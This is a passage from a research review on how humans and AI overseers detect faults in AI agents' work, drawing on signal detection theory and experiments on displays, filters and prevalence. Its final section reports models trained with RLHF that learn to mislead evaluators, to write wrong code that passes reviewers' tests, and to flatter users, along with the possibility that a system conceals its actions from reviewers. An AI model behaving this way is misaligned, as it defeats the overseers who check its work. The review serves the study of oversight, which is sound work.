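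In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both drifts with the same dots. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without, and each time the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. After the drop, the 51 people analysed were less likely to call the in-between dots blue when they got feedback and more likely to when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed in either case.

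Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to behave consistently, but that what they monitor depends on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, they know only how often they say "blue". If they notice that they are saying it less, they may suspect that they are overlooking blue dots and relax their standard. With feedback, they can also see their mistakes. When blue dots are rare, more of those mistakes are false alarms, so people tighten their standard.

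The expansion is less reliable when people search for a well-defined target. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T on either 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts when these were rare. The 98 who received none did not reliably miss more, but they raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues describe two other experiments, one on road hazards and one on cancerous blood cells, in which people became more reluctant to flag rare targets only if they had feedback. Those without feedback did not reliably become more willing to flag them. Withholding feedback therefore seems to weaken or remove the low-prevalence effect more reliably than it reverses it.

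### Why reviewers of AI output may drift either way

Reviewers of AI output seldom learn whether they were right, because an organisation that already knew which approved items were faulty would have little need for the reviewer. People can learn that faults are rare even without feedback on their own decisions, so the lack of feedback may not protect reviewers from the low-prevalence effect.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, called blasts. The students received no feedback in the main part of the experiment, but before each block they learned what share of the pictures showed blasts. They still missed more blasts when blasts were rarer, and at 10% prevalence they missed 51.1%. The radiologists in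 the mammogram study also knew that cancer is rare. A reviewer who has heard that an agent almost never misbehaves could become reluctant to flag in the same way.

The feedback reviewers do receive is probably one-sided. Someone usually investigates a flag, so the reviewer may hear that it was mistaken, but perhaps nobody looks at an approved item again unless it causes visible harm. A reviewer who hears about false alarms but not misses has a reason to flag less, even if misses are the larger problem. Experiments with the opposite imbalance fit this prediction. Caruso and colleagues describe a study in which Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses, and people then reported targets more readily. In another study, on mammograms, summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them flag too freely.

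Concept change is more likely where a fault has no sharp definition and the reviewer doesn't know the base rate. Suppose an agent's serious violations become rare after an update. A reviewer who used to flag leaks of raw supplier data might start flagging summary totals that are merely more detailed than usual. The number of flags might then barely change, and a manager who tracked only that number would conclude that the update had failed. Levari and colleagues similarly suggest that institutions fighting social problems may not recognise their own success, because they judge each new case against milder ones.

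Training may influence which drift occurs. In the experiment with dots, people who did the task with feedback first kept some of their reluctance when the feedback stopped. When Lyu and colleagues also tested rounded and bumpy shapes, the concept did not expand at all for people who had started with feedback. Reviewers who train on rare faults with immediate feedback might carry a strict standard for what counts as a fault into work where nobody corrects them.

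These predictions come from much simpler tasks, such as judging dots, in which a person makes hundreds of quick decisions about one feature. A reviewer may make a few dozen slow decisions about many features. An organisation could check for both drifts by giving its reviewers comparable sets of clear and borderline items every few months. If they flagged more of the borderline items over time, their concept of a fault would have expanded. Missing more of the clear faults would mean they had become reluctant to flag faults or were reading less carefully.

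### Mixing known faults into the work

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people detect more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It interrupted the task with bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback.

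*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other interventions with disappointing results. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Video recording improved detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled a target eliminated the effect, but they also picked something on every trial without a target. When experimenters then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned.

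Becker and colleagues therefore tested whether known targets would still help if they were scattered through the task instead of arriving in a burst. In the first of four experiments, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the real trials, which gave no feedback. In one condition, the experimenters scattered 50 "probe" trials among 250 real ones. Every probe contained a T, and afterwards a red circle showed where it was. The students found more Ts in the real trials when the task included probes, and the benefit was about as large as that of a concentrated burst. Airports use a similar method, in which software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags and notifies the screener when they have found one.

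The benefit extended only to targets like those in the probes. In the second experiment, 160 people looked for either a T or an O, and the experimenters varied how many probes contained each letter. People improved most on a letter that appeared in every probe and not at all on one that never did. In the fourth experiment, 80% of probes contained one letter and 20% the other. The hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the common probe letter, but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, an increase that could be due to chance.

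The third experiment tracked where 32 people looked, and it suggests that the benefit was so narrow because probes changed where people searched more than how long they searched or how much evidence they demanded. With probes, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and the share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. People looked first at items that resembled the common probe letter, but they did not inspect more of the 24 items before giving up, and they were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

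Becker and colleagues also argue that the lack of an increase in false alarms is evidence that probes improved discrimination. This is weaker than the eye-tracking evidence. False alarms were too rare for the experimenters to calculate d′, and a threshold change large enough to produce the overall gain in the fourth experiment would raise them only from 1% to about 1.6%.

Probes helped even without feedback, which suggests that they work largely by making targets seem more common. In the first experiment, they actually raised the share of trials with targets from 10% to 25%. A company would have to add many known faults to have the same effect. If 1% of 10,000 items are faulty, it would need about 1,000 extra faulty items to bring the share to 10%, and about 3,200 to bring it to 25%. The reviewer would have to read these as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted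 cases did not improve sensitivity over a second reader.

Known faults also have to resemble the unknown ones. An organisation that plants only transfers to prohibited recipients may train its reviewers to check the recipient first and the attachment last. They would then get no better at noticing raw invoice rows in report.csv, and could conceivably get worse. Planting a wide range of faults might avoid this, but each kind would appear less often, and the probes in these experiments helped most with the targets they often included.

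### Why voting can fail and recalibration can help

Another possible remedy is to have several people judge each item and take the majority answer. Epping and colleagues tested this with the students' judgements of blood cells, using seven randomly drawn judgements for each picture. Voting usually reduced errors, but at 10% prevalence the majority missed more blasts than the average student, who missed 51.1%.

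Voting strengthens whichever answer most people give. Suppose each of seven people independently has the same chance of missing a fault. If that chance is 30%, the majority misses the fault only 13% of the time. If it is 60%, the majority misses it 71% of the time, and adding more people raises that figure. Pictures vary in difficulty, so a vote can correct occasional errors on the clear ones while making misses on the hard ones almost certain.

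Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts appeared in 20% of the unlabelled pictures. Each user received feedback on only a third of the pictures they saw, which came from a separate set with known answers. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback pictures for some users and 50% for others. Some users answered yes or no, and others gave the probability that the picture showed a blast.

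When blasts made up 50% of the feedback, people missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled pictures but raised more false alarms, so the two error rates became more even. As with probes, the extra blasts raised the target's actual share of all the pictures, from 20% to about 30%. Adding them moves the threshold without necessarily improving discrimination, so it is worthwhile only if the misses it prevents matter more than the false alarms it adds.

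Asking for probabilities made little difference to how often individuals missed faults, but it helped when Epping and colleagues averaged the answers of nine people. A probability shows how unsure someone is, which is lost in a yes-or-no answer. If five people give a picture a 40% chance of showing a blast and four give it 90%, the majority would vote against a blast, but the average is 62%.

The largest improvement came from correcting the probabilities afterwards. Epping and colleagues compared people's answers on the feedback pictures with the truth and used the result to adjust their answers on the others. The formula was

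ln[f(p)/(1 − f(p))] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

where p is the original probability, f(p) is the corrected one, and α and β are chosen to fit the known answers. Raising β moves every probability up, while α makes them more or less extreme. The table gives the approximate share of blasts missed when 20% of the feedback pictures showed blasts.

| Whose answers, and how they were combined | Blasts missed |
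|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% |
| One person, corrected | 58% |
| Nine people, average of yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| Nine people, each corrected before averaging | 55% |
| Nine people, each corrected, then the average corrected too | 9% |

Correcting individuals' answers made their misses more common. When only a fifth of pictures show blasts and the evidence is weak, a well-calibrated probability will often be below 50% even for a real blast, and the experiment counted anything below 50% as a "no". The average of nine such answers is also low, although nine people together have better evidence than one. About three-quarters of the pictures with an average between 29% and 43% did show blasts. With α at 1 and β at about 1.7, the formula would turn an average of 36% into 75%, so such a picture would count as a blast.

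Correcting the average reduced misses to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. As long as α is positive, the correction doesn't change how the pictures rank by suspicion, so it can't improve discrimination. The nine people's combined answers must already have separated blasts from other cells well, but with the cut-off in the wrong place.

A company could try the same with reviewers of agent logs if it had enough logs with known answers. Those logs would need to contain the same kinds of fault as ordinary work, and at a similar rate unless the company adjusted for the difference. The correction can't recover a fault that no reviewer could see in the log.

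People's labelling threshold can also carry over into AI systems trained on their labels. Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on the different sets of labels. Networks trained on the yes-or-no answers of people whose feedback contained 20% blasts missed 24% of blasts in new pictures, not much better than the 28% missed in the labels themselves. Under the same feedback condition, networks trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest. An automated monitor trained on the decisions of reviewers reluctant to flag faults might approve many of the faults they approved.

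## What people see when they review an AI agent

Experiments with striped patches and liver scans can only suggest how people will judge an agent's work. A few small experiments, nearly all from 2026, test this directly. They vary what reviewers see: a one-line request, a full log, a display that highlights the important evidence, or only the requests that a filter passed on. Most of the papers report how often people were right or how many bad actions they approved, without separating discrimination from the threshold, though some papers include enough detail for a reader to separate them.

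### Four displays for the same requests

The invoice case comes from an experiment in which Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays to review 12 requests, six sound and six unsafe. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

The first display, a bare prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the request. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's events in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them by consequence. It showed the user's restriction at the top and, just above the buttons, a statement of what the action would do, with links to the supporting events. Reviewers still had to compare the action with the restriction, because the statement did not label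 the action as a violation.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57% | 16 s |
| Exact request | 43.3% | 90.0% | 68% | 23 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 77% | 39 s |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 82% | 33 s |

People approved fewer unsafe requests, and slightly fewer sound ones, with each fuller display. About three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came between the bare prompt and the full log, as reviewers gained information. The median decision took more than twice as long with the log as with the bare prompt, and reviewers rated the work much more demanding.

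The log and the organised display differ only in how much information the reviewer has to combine, so comparing them nearly isolates integration noise. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the organised display. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer approvals to 3.8 points more. Organising the evidence may help, but the result is also consistent with no effect. There is slightly stronger evidence that it saves time, about five seconds per decision.

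The organised display did no better on violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved 7 of 30 with each display. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement can't convey a chain of steps across several files. There may also have been less room for improvement, since people using the log already approved these violations less often (23%) than unsafe requests in general (33%).

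Neither of the first two displays included the user's restriction. A real user would remember at least part of what they had asked for, so a bare prompt may do less harm in practice than it did in the experiment.

### How much of the change is better discrimination

If denying a request counts as flagging it, the published counts give the following values.

| Display | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | k | c |
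|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 1.38 | 0.75 |
| Exact request | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 1.28 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| Organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 1.07 | 0.19 |

From the first row to the last, d′ rises by 0.52 and c falls by 0.57. Because c equals k − d′/2, where k is the reviewer's threshold, better discrimination alone lowers c by 0.26, roughly half of the fall. The remaining 0.31 comes from a lower k, meaning that reviewers with fuller displays were readier to flag.

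The same division applies to approvals. If reviewers with the organised display had kept the bare-prompt threshold of 1.38, they would have approved about 35% of unsafe requests and 92% of sound ones. They actually approved 24% and 86%. Better discrimination accounts for about 20 points of the 31-point fall in unsafe approvals, and the lower threshold accounts for the other 11. This assumes that the fuller displays made signs of a fault easier to see without changing how much sound requests varied in how suspicious they looked.

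Treating every decision as independent gives rough 95% intervals of 0.30 to 0.84 for the fall in c, −0.02 to 1.06 for the rise in d′, and −0.12 to 0.74 for the fall in k. The true intervals are wider because each person made 12 decisions. Reviewers clearly caught more unsafe requests with the organised display than with the bare prompt, but we can't firmly establish how much of that came from telling safe and unsafe requests apart and how much from flagging more freely. The differences in d′ and c between the log and the organised display are both small enough to be chance.

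Reviewers who saw only the bare prompt had a d′ of 1.26, whereas prompts that look identical give a d′ of zero. This may be partly because a third of the unsafe requests were local violations, which reviewers can sometimes recognise from the request itself. The reviewers denied 54 unsafe requests. Even if those included all 40 local violations, they must also have denied 14 of the 80 cumulative ones, or 17.5%, compared with 8.3% of sound requests. Perhaps the descriptions of sound and unsafe requests differed in other ways.

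The paper gives separate counts for each kind of violation for the two fuller displays. d′ was 1.83 for local violations and 1.50 for cumulative ones with the log, and 2.01 and 1.67 with the organised display. Cumulative violations were harder to detect by about the same amount with both displays, even though the organised display connected the steps for the reviewer.

All four groups were reluctant to flag. Half the requests were unsafe, so if both errors are equally bad, the ideal c is zero. Reviewers with the bare prompt behaved as though wrongly denying a sound request were 2.6 times as bad as approving an unsafe one. They may have expected fewer unsafe requests, or felt that their job was to let the agent get on with its work. Their decisions were right 68% of the time, and a neutral criterion would have raised that to 73% with no improvement in discrimination. Reviewers with the organised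 display were already close to neutral, so the same change would have raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

A neutral criterion may be wrong in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are much rarer. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and reviewers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, they would stop four or five unsafe requests and 82 or 83 sound ones with the bare prompt. With the organised display, they would stop seven or eight unsafe requests and about 140 sound ones. Switching to the organised display would be worthwhile if approving an unsafe request were at least 19 times as bad as denying a sound one. The assumption of constant rates is doubtful, though, because people become more reluctant to flag when targets are rare.

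Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, with only 20 for each display, and did not register their analysis in advance. Professional reviewers might behave differently. The statements in the organised display were always correct, but in a separate test, the monitoring software meant to produce them recognised 69 of 80 cumulative violations, and only 51 when some of the agent's records were missing. A reviewer who relied on the statements would sometimes miss a violation because the software had missed the connection. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers notice when a summary is wrong or incomplete.

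### Faster and more confident, but not clearly more accurate

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, led by researchers at Microsoft, describes three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's trace lists its steps alongside summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people ran the agent themselves. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 produced a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was the agent estimating a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

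In the second study, people judged finished tasks using one of three handmade summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, or a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

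Many of the people who accepted wrong answers said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. They had read the evidence but inferred too much from it. An agent can follow a sensible plan, visit the right website and still read the wrong price. A summary of the plan leaves out the details that would reveal this mistake, so the wrong answer looks sound.

The third study combined the checklist with the full trace and added highlights and links between them. Each person judged four answers with this new display and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the original trace and 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two decisions out of 48. The paper also gives average confidence for each type of decision, on a scale from 1 to 7, and readers can work out from these averages how many decisions of each type there were.

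| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught the same number of errors with both displays. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two sound answers that they rejected with the original trace. With the usual correction for extreme rates, those two decisions would raise d′ from about 1.4 to 2.2, so d′ means very little with so few trials.

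The change in confidence is more worrying than the lack of change in accuracy. With the original trace, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so an organisation could have sent low-confidence approvals to someone else. With the new display, people were equally confident in the right and wrong answers they accepted. However, each condition had only 11 missed errors, and the 95% interval for the rise in confidence runs from almost nothing to a very large effect.

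The checklist may have contributed. The researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received a green tick. On the other hand, participants could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. That may have hidden differences between the displays that would appear when people have less time.

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested another way of selecting evidence. They examined 96 agent logs and found that the average log had 12 steps, of which only about 3 were needed to check the answer. Their software picks out the web pages the agent relied on and reopens them as working pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. A reviewer can then change a filter or correct a search without starting again.

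Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with a standard display of the answer and its sources. Both displays included the full log. When people reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it, and they found the work easier. Average confidence over all trials was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it. Accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, but the difference was not significant.

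When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. When the agent was right, they did so in 27 trials with HANSEL and 25 without it. If the improvement is real, it looks like better discrimination, because people did better on both faulty and sound answers. But each difference is only two trials. Someone who noticed an error but couldn't find the right answer also counted as wrong, so these figures aren't quite hit rates.

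When people used HANSEL, they finished half of the trials that ended in a right answer without leaving the display, compared with 5% when they used the standard display. With the standard display, they often repeated the agent's search in a separate browser. Zhang and colleagues saw that some participants checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions but not whether it had taken them correctly, which resembles accepting an answer because the process looked reasonable.

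Relying on selected evidence is safe only if the selection includes the fault. HANSEL's software found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. In the experiment's four wrong answers, a reviewer could see the agent's mistakes, such as searching in the wrong city or choosing the wrong sort order, on the reopened pages. An experiment that left out the decisive page in some trials would test whether people still go looking for it. If they don't, they might save time on ordinary cases but miss faults on the pages that the software leaves out.

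### Requests that have already passed a filter

An organisation can also reduce reviewers' work by limiting which requests reach them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of doing this. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the agent's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Yan calls this "overreach".

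One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. People in the third group first wrote their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| How requests reached the person | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | Overreach that went ahead |
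|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| After a model's filter | 10 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| After the person's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

People who wrote their own rules let the most overreach through. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions themselves during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

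The comparison of approval rates is exploratory and imperfect, because an action reached people in the third group only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. Those who most objected to it may have blocked it in advance with "never". This can't explain the whole difference, because even if people had denied every overreach action that their rules handled automatically, they would still have approved 133 of 245 (54%), more than either of the other groups. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, but the gap between groups in how much overreach they blocked was similar among the participants assigned at random.

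The evidence on the screen can't explain the difference either, because the prompts described each action in the same words for every group. The base rates make the result more surprising. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts when people saw every action, 70% after the model's filter, and 52% after people's own rules. An ideal reviewer who knew this would have denied requests more readily in the two filtered groups. People also usually flag more when they see more targets, but the filtered groups flagged less.

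People may have assumed that a request which had passed a filter was more likely to be acceptable, or felt that their rules had already protected them. Choosing "ask" may also have made them think of an action as one they might allow. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Approvals of overreach alone also can't show whether people raised their threshold for denying a request or became worse at telling overreach from necessary actions. Separating the two would also require the share of necessary actions that people denied at the same prompts.

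That calculation is possible for the people who saw every action. They denied 60% of overreach and about 6% of necessary actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.66. Like the volunteers in the approval study, they were reluctant to flag. If allowing overreach and denying a necessary action were equally bad, the ideal c at that base rate would have been about 0.25.

Some participants may simply have disagreed with the answer key. In the group that saw every action, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most people would probably find helpful. But the third group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. Excluding the phone call, the three groups' approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%.

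The model's filter passed all seven overreaching actions on to people for review, and people approved nearly half of them. A company that measured only how many risky requests its filter caught would have recorded a perfect score. Asking participants whether they felt in control would not have exposed the problem either, because participants in all three groups reported that they did.

### Reviewing outside an experiment

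People in an experiment know that someone is checking their decisions, and they have little else to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports less careful habits among software practitioners, based on interviews with 18 and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. About 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

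Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. That rate alone can't establish that users are careless. Stronger evidence is that a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Under the ideal rule, reviewers should indeed be more careful when missing a problem would do more harm. These survey answers are self-reported, so respondents may be less careful than they say.

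*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Like the invoice case, this is an extreme form of removed signal.

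In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the prompts. Signal detection theory barely applies to these cases, because nobody looked at any evidence. Zhong and colleagues argue, though, that frequent prompts with little information drive people to allow everything. If they are right, better displays might help partly by making review seem worth the effort. A short experiment with attentive volunteers would miss this effect. Public reports can't show how large it is, because they seldom record the times a prompt prevented harm.

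### AI overseers and accounts of checking

Organisations also use AI models to review other models' work, and these overseers can respond quite differently to a display. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the five overseers worked on 19 tasks. Each recommendation either was correct or broke exactly one of several requirements, such as a low price or good service. Each overseer's prompt described the overseer as an independent quality reviewer, stated that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and included real customer reviews.

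The overseer saw either no explanation of how the assistant had reached its recommendation or one of three explanations: a four-step summary, a detailed walk through every requirement, or the detailed version with an added claim to have double-checked one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, that claim was false. The table combines results from all five overseers in the version of the experiment where the reviews did not say which restaurant they were about.

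| Account shown | Sound recommendations rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with an added claim of checking | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers missed four of about 285 faulty recommendations when they saw no account, and none of about 285 when they saw a detailed one. In 98% of the cases where they caught a faulty recommendation, they also named the requirement it had broken, so they weren't catching errors just by rejecting everything. But they rejected about 60 more sound recommendations.

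The apparent rise in d′ is unreliable, because a single missed error would have lowered the last value from about 2.7 to 2.3. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account would be worth showing only if missing an error were about 15 times as bad as rejecting a sound recommendation.

The average hides large differences between models. False rejections rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 37% to 58% for Gemma-3-27B. They rose much less for two versions of Claude Opus, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen was almost equally confident whether it accepted a sound recommendation or wrongly rejected one, so its stated confidence would not have helped anyone find its mistakes. Gemma's confidence was about 16 points lower on a 100-point scale when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation than when it accepted one.

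When each review was labelled with its restaurant, overseers stopped complaining that they couldn't tell which restaurant it described, and every overseer made fewer false rejections. Longer accounts still increased false rejections, and Qwen's rate rose from 25% to 65% even with labels. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it. Longer accounts contain more claims to confirm, which may be why they led to more rejections.

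Length alone seems unlikely to be the cause, because the longest account led to no more rejections than the one before it. The false claim of checking also didn't persuade any overseer to overlook an error. However, the disproof was always visible, and each error broke only one clear requirement. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a detailed account can distract an overseer from a fault buried in a long log, or cover for missing evidence. The accounts also came from fixed templates, not from a model trained to win approval.

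Above all, these reviewers were models, and nobody has shown the same material to people. Fuller displays went with a lower c in both this experiment and the approval study. But the volunteers in the approval study were reluctant to flag at first and moved towards neutral, while the models already flagged too much and then flagged even more. The added material also differed, because the volunteers received a trustworthy record containing the evidence of a violation and the models received only the assistant's own claims about its work.

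The closest comparison with human reviewers is the Microsoft checklist, whose green ticks also repeated the agent's claims. People who saw it rejected no correct answers and were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With so few decisions, this only hints that people might be less careful when they see a long account of checking. Having people judge the same recommendations from Chen and colleagues' 19 tasks with and without the accounts could test this directly.

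## AI systems that affect the evidence about themselves

An AI agent writes much of the evidence that its reviewers read, so how visible a fault is can depend on the agent that committed it. A hit rate measured on one version of an agent may then be wrong for the next version, even if the reviewers, the display and the base rate stay the same. Low-dose medical scans differ in this respect, because the grain in the image doesn't depend on whether the patient has a tumour.

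Suppose an agent commits 50 blatant faults and 50 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the blatant faults and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55% overall. Developers then train the agent on the reviewer's decisions, and it stops committing the faults that the reviewer flagged. Of the 45 faults that remain, 40 are subtle, and the reviewer catches only 12 or 13, about 28%. The agent has improved, because the reviewer now misses about 32 faults instead of 45. But an organisation that still assumed the reviewer caught 55% of faults would infer from a dozen flags that only about 10 had got through. Training could also make the agent's faults harder to catch. If it instead turned every blatant fault into a subtle one, the reviewer would miss 80 of the 100.

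Visibility can change in this way because training rewards whatever wins people's approval, because a model's written reasoning drifts from readable language, or because a system deliberately conceals what it is doing. The first two can happen without the system aiming to hide anything.

### Training that rewards approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of certain wrong outputs, the model can score higher by producing more of them.

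In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. The evaluators didn't know whether an output was produced before or after the training.

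Too few human ratings existed to train the programming model on, so Wen and colleagues rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63).

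| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Judgements in error, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgements of the same task | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, reward learned from general preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Training barely increased the share of correct outputs. For every hundred programs, approvals rose by 14.3 and mistaken judgements by 14.4. Each extra approval adds a mistake if the program is wrong and removes one if it is correct. Since the two totals rose by almost the same amount, nearly all the change must have come from approvals of wrong programs, and the evaluators rejected correct ones about as often as before. Combined with the miss rates in the table, this means that d′ fell by about 0.48 and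 c rose by 0.24, while the threshold k did not change. Removing signal while keeping the threshold fixed produces the same pattern.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on their tests. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for one answer, while the original model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other.

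Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model saw no passage at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to be right, only to sound right. When they repeated the training for the general-preference reward with full passages, a newer model and some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it also didn't fall as the reward rose, so the shortened passages can't fully explain the original result.

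Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human judgements or the programming experiment. The code for that experiment had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have rewarded dense, unreadable code. Even so, the longer version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, says they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect. It also includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that many companies cut their training texts short, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. Their setup is therefore plausible, but not necessarily typical. The programming result seems sturdier than the others. It is reasonable evidence that rewarding a stand-in for human approval can make errors harder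 to catch, but weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

The critics accept that training on people's reactions can reward a model for misleading them, and say this has happened in products. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". A later theoretical analysis, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sets out conditions under which a bias in the rewards learned from people's preferences carries over into the trained model's behaviour.

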